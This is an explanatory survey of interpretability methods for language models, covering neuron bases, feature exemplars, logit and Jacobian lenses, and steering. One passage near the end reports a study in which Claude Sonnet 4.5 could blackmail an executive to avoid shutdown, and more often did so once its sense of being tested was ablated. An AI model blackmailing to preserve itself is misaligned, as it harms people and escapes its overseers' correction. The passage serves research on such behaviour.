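Dictionaries became popular because neurons seemed illegible, but in 2026 several groups of researchers challenged that premise. One challenge concerns where to measure a neuron's activity. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP computes one number. The down-projection then multiplies each number by that neuron's own fixed vector and adds up the results into a single vector, which goes into the residual stream. The units of this summed vector have no special status, just like the units of the residual stream. Studies that compared SAE features with "neurons" had often used this vector instead of the neurons' own numbers.

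In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using the numbers from before the down-projection. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb ("are") to the incorrect one ("is"). For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of examples to rank the units by their estimated contribution to this preference, then tested the highest-ranked units on 40 new pairs. If a set of units is sufficient, the preference should survive when every other unit is held at its average activity. If the set is also complete, holding only those units at their averages should remove the preference.

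Measuring before the down-projection rather than after it reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. SAE features still did somewhat better until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's contribution. About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests, a set as sparse as the one SAE features provided. Because neurons are parts of the network itself, using them also avoids the unexplained remainder that a dictionary leaves. But subject–verb agreement is a simple task, and the neurons in a small set may not have clear meanings. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

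*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes a much broader claim. Nick Cammarata, who wrote it and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original evidence for superposition in Inception v1. The essay argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread that evidence. They had seen the code for a car spread across several neurons for dogs and assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but nothing in the network reads it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training images the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in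 the original.

For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Some apparent exceptions came from poor tools. For example, one neuron responded to the Titanic and also seemed to have unrelated jobs. In many of those seemingly unrelated cases the next word was "boat", but the audit's software missed the connection because it analyzed only the preceding text.

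Cammarata attributes most of the remaining exceptions to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new patterns related to those it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished neuron would probably have called it polysemantic, but the "diy" stage shows how the other two patterns are connected. A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so this kind of account risks explaining too much. Tracking the neuron through training gives some protection, because the links then have to appear in the right order. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation is counted and on what is considered a single thing.

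The reaction was divided. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* adds that Christopher Potts of Stanford University regarded the argument as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's percentages are correct, because labelling every neuron does not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a complex behaviour. Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is still an open question.

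### How many neurons, and where the overlap remains

In November, Goodfire followed with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one kind of job or one whose effects greatly outweighed those of the others, although they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

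These figures look less favourable as counts of neurons than as percentages. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 models need per token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if all of those neurons had excellent labels, nobody could read 286,000 labels for each token. The post also notes that Goodfire's model has an always-on shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

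Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a neuron's meaning. Most earlier work looked at the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text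 than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A network can have legible neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLPs, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B show why the residual stream needs compression. Each of its 32 MLPs has 14,336 neurons, and all of them write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. A researcher who wants to know what an MLP is doing can reasonably begin with its neurons. The residual stream has no comparable units, so decomposing one of its activation vectors still requires a dictionary or some other source of candidate directions.

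## Tracing a code to the inputs that activate it

The most direct way to find out what a neuron, a dictionary feature or a direction means is to see which inputs activate it. The researcher runs a large body of text (a corpus) through the network and records the code's activation at every token. Passages on which the code was active are called exemplars. The researcher looks for something they have in common, then tests that idea on new text.

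Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used fairly typical settings. They ran two million tokens through a language model and kept 15 exemplars for each feature, each with the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Ten exemplars came from the strongest activations, and the other five came from a sample weighted towards strong ones. Such short passages are quick to read, but they can leave out context the code depends on. Many features were no longer active when the model saw only the shortened passage.

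### A rejected description and a better one

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. A language model read such inputs for one feature in the language model Qwen3-4B and described the feature as active on English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this description with a system that writes new sentences, measures the feature's activation on them, and then accepts, rejects or revises the description. The description implied that "won't" and "don't" would activate the feature, but neither did. The second description was much narrower and said that the feature detects the ending of "can't".

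The exemplars presumably contained "can't", which is a negative contraction, so the first description fitted them. More exemplars of the same kind would not have helped. For example, suppose a corpus has 1,000 contractions with "n't", of which 200 are "can't", and the feature is active 200 times, on 190 of the "can't"s and 10 unrelated words.

| Description | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
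| Contractions with "n't" | 190/200 = 95% | 190/1,000 = 19% |
| "can't" | 190/200 = 95% | 190/200 = 95% |

Specificity here is the share of the code's activations that fit the description (statisticians would call it precision). Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the code. Exemplars are all inputs that activated the code, so they give evidence only about specificity. Measuring sensitivity takes inputs chosen because they fit the description, whether or not they activate the code.

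A first description can also be too narrow. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. The feature was also active on division by zero and on functions that received invalid input, so "typos in code" was too narrow as well. They described it as responding to a broad variety of errors in code, and suspect that other features cover further kinds of error. Each test was informative because two candidate descriptions predicted different results.

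### Strong and weak activations

The best-known feature from the same study is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It came from a dictionary of 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. Nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations also included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). The ratings were high for strong activations and fell as the activations weakened.

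Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is present, or how central an example the text is. The weak activations might also be interference from overlapping codes, a fault of the dictionary, or a sign that the description is slightly wrong. Someone who read only the top examples would not see these weak activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most, which is a good reason to name the feature after them. But a monitor that treated any activation above zero as a mention of the bridge would also flag text about other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts the label at very high activations but objects that a feature is not the same as its highest-activating examples.

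In some units, different strengths may go with different subjects. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assign each concept its own range of a unit's activity:

range = from μ − τσ to μ + τσ

Here μ is the unit's average activity on texts about the concept, σ is its standard deviation, and τ sets the width of the range. In a version of Llama tested on news stories, one unit was associated mainly with science and technology. Stories that activated it near the middle of its range for that subject were about microchips. Near the bottom, the stories also touched on sport or world affairs, and near the top on business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. Suppressing a unit only within one concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than silencing it completely.

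The ranges were distinct mainly in the units most strongly associated with a concept, and overlapped heavily in other units. Haider and colleagues also looked at entries of the vector that one layer passes to the next. These entries have no special status as units, so unsurprisingly they mix subjects. The examples still show why an interpreter should divide a code's activity into bands and draw example inputs from each, along with some inputs on which the code is inactive.

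### Starting from a concept

The search can also run the other way, from a concept to the code for it. The researcher collects one set of inputs that contain the concept and another set that do not, and averages the activation vectors in each set. The difference of means is then a candidate direction for the concept:

w = (average vector with the concept) − (average vector without it)

The sentences about a concept and the comparison sentences should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In the toy network with four units, the code for "bridge" lay along (1, 1, 0, 0). Suppose that the fourth unit is active for travel writing, and that the sentences about bridges all come from travel guides and have an average activity of (3, 3, 0, 2). If the comparison sentences come from elsewhere and average (0, 0, 0, 0), the difference is (3, 3, 0, 2), which is partly a code for travel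 writing. A travel guide's sentence about hotels, with activity (0, 0, 0, 2), would then give a reading of 4 although it mentions no bridge. If the comparison sentences also come from travel guides, they average (0, 0, 0, 2), and the difference is (3, 3, 0, 0), which is the direction of the code for "bridge".

A linear probe learns the direction from labelled examples instead. It turns an activation vector h into a probability that the concept is present:

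p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is close to 1 for inputs with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. A probe often separates its examples better than a difference of means, because it can give less weight to units that vary for unrelated reasons.

Neither method shows what the network does with the information. Suppose the third toy unit is active only in long sentences, and every later layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe could use the unit to identify long sentences perfectly, but setting it to zero would not change the output. A probe may also combine information about the words in the residual stream into an answer that no later layer computes. Steering along a direction can show whether the network uses that direction.

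Researchers also use contrasting inputs to pick out dictionary features. For each feature they compute a standardized difference:

d = (average activation with the concept − average activation without it) / s

where s is the typical spread of the activations within each set. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this formula to compare step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text, and took the 100 highest-scoring features in each model and layer. Other researchers had called features chosen in this way "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's favourite words into text that contained no reasoning. In their main experiments, this noticeably raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and texts. Many of these features were probably detecting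 words such as "wait" that are common in written reasoning.

For 248 of the features that passed this test, a language model looked for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature strongly, and it reworded reasoning that had activated the feature until the paraphrase no longer activated it. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the 248 tracked reasoning itself. Their standard is strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples, and a feature that tracked reasoning with only occasional errors might also have failed.

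They also explain why a sparse dictionary might favour such words. When the directions are perpendicular, the sparsity term with weight λ reduces the strength along each one by λ/2 and removes any that are weaker than that. If λ is 0.3, a word like "wait", with a strength of 1 along a single direction, keeps a strength of 0.85. Reasoning that varies from text to text may have the same total strength spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each, in which case the sparsity term removes all of it. So the models may still represent reasoning in a form that no single feature captures.

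### Synthesized inputs

A corpus may not include the input that would activate a code most strongly. Input synthesis constructs one. It starts from an arbitrary input x, calculates how the activation a(x) would change if each number in x changed slightly, and moves x a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η·∇a(x)

where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the input shows what the code responds to. This suits images, because any set of pixel values is a picture of some kind. With text, the result usually lies somewhere between the vectors of real words. Some researchers force it to match actual words, but *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) leaves it free. A free vector can activate the code more strongly, but then someone has to interpret the vector.

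Many researchers now ask a language model to write the inputs. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer* for a feature that another system had described as active on third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written to fit that description, about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report, gave an activation of zero. Their own system proposed that the feature was active on film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles gave 12.44. The strongest activation on record for the feature was 2.97, so the stored exemplars were far below its limit. The same word might have worked just as well in an ordinary sentence, so the example does not show that the titles matter.

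### One concept in several forms

If a code is active for the same thing in very different forms, its description is less likely to rest on a superficial similarity. The Halle Berry unit in the human brain was one such code. In 2021, OpenAI announced that CLIP, its system for relating pictures to text, contained similar units, called multimodal neurons. The main example in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) is a neuron that responded to pictures of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* compares it with the Halle Berry unit. No simple shape can explain either unit's response. However, the CLIP neuron's meaning is a loose family of associations with spiders, which neither "spider" nor "Spider-Man" fully describes.

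The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed similar tests in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary only on text, but the feature was also active on photographs of the bridge. They then gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every example they give, this feature had the highest average activation of the dictionary's 34 million features. Several of those languages don't use the Latin alphabet, so the feature is unlikely to be responding to English spelling. When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

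To search for such codes systematically, a researcher can run translations of the same passages through the network and keep the codes that are active in every language. The researcher also needs to run unrelated passages in the same languages, to rule out codes for something else the translations have in common, such as a code for encyclopedia articles rather than for the bridge.

### The interpretability illusion

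The inputs that activate a code most strongly can share a clear theme that disappears when the researcher changes the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, after running 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and examining units of its final layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and mostly described historical events. Those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. Any one of these corpora alone would have led a researcher to a confident but wrong description of the unit.

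Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a unit, but in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but each unit averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators' errors but mainly to the geometry of BERT's activity. Each corpus occupied its own region of the activation space, and a linear classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences were close together. The sentences farthest in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, even if the network doesn't use that direction. Directions chosen at random produced patterns about as often as the units did.

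They recommend testing every description on several corpora. Pooling the corpora may not help. In 62% of their comparisons between two corpora, the ten highest activations in one corpus were all higher than any in the other, so the top ten from the combined text would all have come from that corpus.

As with BERT's units, results for dictionary features can depend on the choice of text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in two language models, using four measures of how well a description predicts a feature's activity. Scores changed even between two broad collections of text, where a feature's speciality is a less likely explanation than it would be between Wikipedia and computer code. On one measure, the ten best-scoring features in each collection overlapped less than chance would predict. On three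 measures, drawing different exemplars from the same corpus changed the ranking about as much as switching collections did. The average scores hardly moved and the descriptions stayed similar in wording, so neither would have alerted a researcher to the problem. A good score for one feature is therefore weak evidence unless it holds up with new exemplars and another corpus.

### Matching inputs that fail to activate the code

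Sensitivity may be low because the description is too broad, as it was for "can't", or because the code itself is inactive on some instances of what it represents, as the Arabic feature was on some occurrences of "al-". Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias, and partly because a feature may be more specific than its exemplars suggest.

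Tian and colleagues avoided the second difficulty by not using a description. They showed a language model a feature's exemplars and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these texts that activated it. They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for the model Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of those tested had exemplars with a very clear theme. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

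When new texts failed to activate a feature, it was rarely because they were poor matches for the feature's exemplars. People compared 62 of these texts with the exemplars, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the exemplars, compared with 83% of genuine exemplars.

Most features therefore did well on this test, but those in larger dictionaries did worse. Average sensitivity was 92 to 94% in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 85 to 87% in those with a million. These averages exclude features that were too rare to supply 15 exemplars or that needed a longer passage to become active, which made up 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

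Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked at rarer features, using paraphrases as the new inputs:

sensitivity = probability that the feature is active on a paraphrase, given that it was active on the original

One type of sparse autoencoder keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets all the others to zero. If k is 2 and three features score 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, the third is inactive. A paraphrase that changes the last two scores to 2.99 and 3.02 switches the second feature off and the third on, although the network's activity has barely changed. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, because it moved the cutoff down to where many scores lie close together. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, while those farthest above it dropped out in 0.6%.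 The sensitivity of rare features rose by 8.8 percentage points when training included a term to keep active features ranked above their competitors despite changes in wording.

Some of these failures are correct behavior. For example, a feature for "can't" should switch off when a paraphrase replaces "can't" with "cannot". Tian and colleagues found that letting more features be active at once was associated with higher sensitivity, while Huang and colleagues found that it lowered the sensitivity of rare features. Both results may be right, since Tian and colleagues had excluded most rare features and tested mainly other kinds of autoencoder.

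## Tracing a code to the outputs it promotes

Exemplars show when a code is active but not what the network does with it. To find that out, an interpreter can start by comparing the code with the rows of the unembedding, the matrix at the transformer's output. Each row belongs to a known token, and a code that points in roughly the same direction as a row makes that token more likely to come next.

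### Direct projection

Direct projection multiplies a code by the unembedding and ranks the vocabulary by the result. Suppose the four-unit toy network has a vocabulary of only three words. The table lists each word's row in the unembedding and that row's dot products with the codes for "bridge", u = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and "dog", v = (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0).

| Word | Row of the unembedding | Bridge code | Dog code |
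|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco | (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| bark | (0.2, 0, 0.9, 0) | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| the | (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Each result is how much the word's score rises when the code's strength rises by 1. The bridge code raises "Francisco" far more than the other words, so it probably relates to San Francisco. The dog code raises "bark" most, but it raises "Francisco" almost as much because it shares the first unit with the bridge code. A list of promoted words can therefore include some that appear only because of interference.

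A higher score doesn't always make a word more likely. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each word's probability proportional to e^score. If all three words start with a score of 0, each has a probability of one third. Adding the bridge code changes this to 60% for "Francisco", 21% for "bark" and 19% for "the". The probability of "the" has fallen even though its score has risen, because the score of "Francisco" rose more.

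The calculation is a single matrix multiplication and requires no text, but it covers only the direct route from the code to the output. Later layers can also read the code and write other codes, and much of the code's influence may be indirect.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The same multiplication works on a whole activation vector. This is the logit lens ("logit" is another name for a score before the softmax), which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

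logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before unembedding. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes the result as the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

The logit lens works best near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the vector. Codes in earlier layers only have to be usable by later layers, so they need not resemble any row of the unembedding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the model. The logit lens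 fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to research cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

The tuned lens is designed to correct for differences between layers. For each layer, researchers train a linear map and a fixed offset so that the projected vector matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts that output better than the logit lens at every depth, but its training also favors producing the answer early. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the model, its advantage came almost entirely from the offset, which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore predict the output well without accurately describing what the vector contains.

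### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds patterns that make the model more likely to use a particular word now or later in the text. It rests on a derivative. If a unit at layer ℓ changes by a tiny amount, each unit of the final vector changes in response, and the Jacobian is the table of all those rates of change. The J-lens averages this table over many texts and positions:

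J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or any later one. The lens then applies the average to an activation vector before the unembedding:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector as it is, this reduces to the logit lens.

Suppose an early layer of the toy network marks a bridge by activating only the fourth unit, e = (0, 0, 0, 1), and a later layer adds (1, 1, 0, 0) times that unit's activity. The original activity stays in the residual stream, so J·e = (1, 1, 0, 1).

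| Word | Direct projection of e | Projection of J·e |
|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 0 | 1.7 |
| bark | 0 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Direct projection suggests that the early code is about "the", while the J-lens, which accounts for the later layer, gives "Francisco". The same calculation can start from the word. Multiplying J on the left by the row for "Francisco" gives (0.9, 0.8, 0, 1.7), that word's J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that moving the code slightly in this direction raises the word's score more, on average, than an equal move in any other direction.

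The averaging is meant to separate what a code usually does from what it does in one text. If the later layer responded to the fourth unit in only half of all texts, the average effect on "Francisco" would be 0.85, although the effect in any one text would be either 1.7 or 0. To reduce this mismatch, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's activation vectors into eight clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each.

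For their main lens, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though ten passages were enough to beat the older lenses. They tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model had to work out. On every set, the J-lens ranked that concept higher than the other two did, but its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda explains why a Jacobian should work better than the tuned lens's trained map. The trained map captures whatever tends to follow when the model represents basketball, including associations the model has not yet computed, whereas a Jacobian captures only the outputs that slightly strengthening "basketball" would make more likely. He also notes that much of the J-lens's measured lead over the logit lens disappears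 when the J-lens is restricted to the current position. For example, after reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" well before the word is a likely output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the J-lens as an average over expected future outputs and breaks it down into predictions about a few concepts over a short horizon.

The lens can also describe a direction, such as a dictionary feature, instead of an activation vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks every token by the dot product of its J-lens vector with the direction, and also looks for a small set of J-lens vectors that add up to approximately the direction. The ranking can contain many near-synonyms because their vectors overlap, while the sum tends to include only one of them.

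### Experiments on the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that can be built by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Only a small part of the model's activity lies in this space. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

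To find out whether the model uses these vectors, they exchanged one for another:

h′ = h + V·(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two vectors, c holds the strength of each in h, and σ swaps the two strengths. In the toy network, h = (3, 3, 0, 0) is 4.24 times the bridge code plus none of the dog code. Swapping the strengths gives (3, 0, 3, 0), which lowers the score of "Francisco" from 5.1 to 2.7 and raises the score of "bark" from 0.6 to 3.3. The strengths in c account for the overlap between the codes, so the false dog reading of 2.12 doesn't enter the calculation.

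For one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens but in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

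Swapping the concepts took effect at a depth about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it. If the concept swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the code for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda's team replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some of the prompts Nanda examined there, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the case for separate steps is weaker on those prompts.

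A code that stands for a country should work for any question about that country. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the code for "France" with the code for "China" on prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. But across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The swap failed more often when the original concept was weak in the J-lens, so the model may represent those concepts along other directions.

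They also averaged activation vectors to get a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-lens strengths at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

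The J-space does not carry everything the model uses. Given a passage in Spanish, the model answered questions about it correctly. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Labeling the code "Spanish" therefore correctly predicts the model's answers about the language, but not which language it will write in.

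Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain, a limited store whose contents are available to many processes at once. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), an invited commentary, describes several close similarities. Nanda accepts that the model has a kind of working memory but takes no strong position on the comparison. An interpreter can use the lens without deciding whether the comparison holds.

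### Where the J-lens falls short

The lens can identify only concepts that have their own token. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts relate. Gurnee and colleagues found the results mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and sometimes in later layers. They can't tell whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it.

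Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested and was biased by how common tokens are. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and the comparison depends heavily on what the score measures. Even in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but that is not its purpose.

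An imperfect direction causes more trouble when it is used to change a model than when it is used to read one. As Nanda notes, removing the direction takes out only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also adds more of the direction's error. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, also concludes that the Jacobian is more useful for reading a model than for changing it. In that study, erasing a direction made the answer worse in 3 of 25 cases.

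### Steering as a causal test

Projection and the J-lens predict what a small change would do. Steering makes the change and lets the rest of the network run. Researchers often clamp a dictionary feature's activation, which means holding it at a chosen value. Ablating a code means subtracting just enough of it to bring its reading to zero.

How strong a push must be to change the output depends on the text. With the activity (3, 0, 3, 0), the toy network's scores are 3.3 for "bark" and 2.7 for "Francisco", and a push of 0.57 along the bridge code makes them equal. With (0, 0, 3, 0), the scores are 2.7 and 0, and making them equal takes a push of 2.5. A fixed strength could therefore make a code seem to have a large effect in one text and none in another. Features also differ in their usual range of activation, so the same strength can be small for one feature and extreme for another.

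One solution is to fix the size of the effect instead. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) adjusted the clamped value until the next-token probabilities had changed by a set amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if the probabilities of two words change from 50% each to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.2. When each feature changes the output by the same amount, an experimenter can compare the kinds of change they produce.

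A very strong push can make almost any code appear to control the model. In the toy network, adding 42.4u, ten times the bridge code's earlier strength, to (0, 0, 3, 0) gives (30, 30, 3, 0). If the model then rescales the vector to its original length of 3, the third unit falls from 3 to about 0.2. The push therefore adds the bridge code but also removes most of what the network represented before. The output may then be repetitive, incoherent, or about bridges regardless of the text's subject. The model that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge had been pushed this way, so its claim was good evidence of the feature's subject but weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

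Any large disturbance changes the output somehow, so a change alone does not confirm a description. The description should predict the particular change, as "ant" predicted 6, and a random direction of the same length should not produce it. Effects that appear only where the description predicts them are especially informative. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read the message. The model named lightning when it reported what it had detected, but the vector did not make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply.

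That experiment needs a further control, because a push might just make a model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it has noticed anything. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* raises this concern and counts a success only if the model both detects a thought and correctly identifies it. It found no such effect in Llama at any of the layers and strengths it tried. *Steering off Course* (2025) applied several other steering methods to models they had not been tested on, and found that results varied widely between models. An effect in one model therefore does not show that a similar code in another model has the same role.

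Ablation can show that a code influences behaviour even when the model never mentions that influence. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. As the model read the company's emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the model wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

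### Three ways to describe a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs, using three methods:

- MaxAct gives a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly, as in the work on exemplars.
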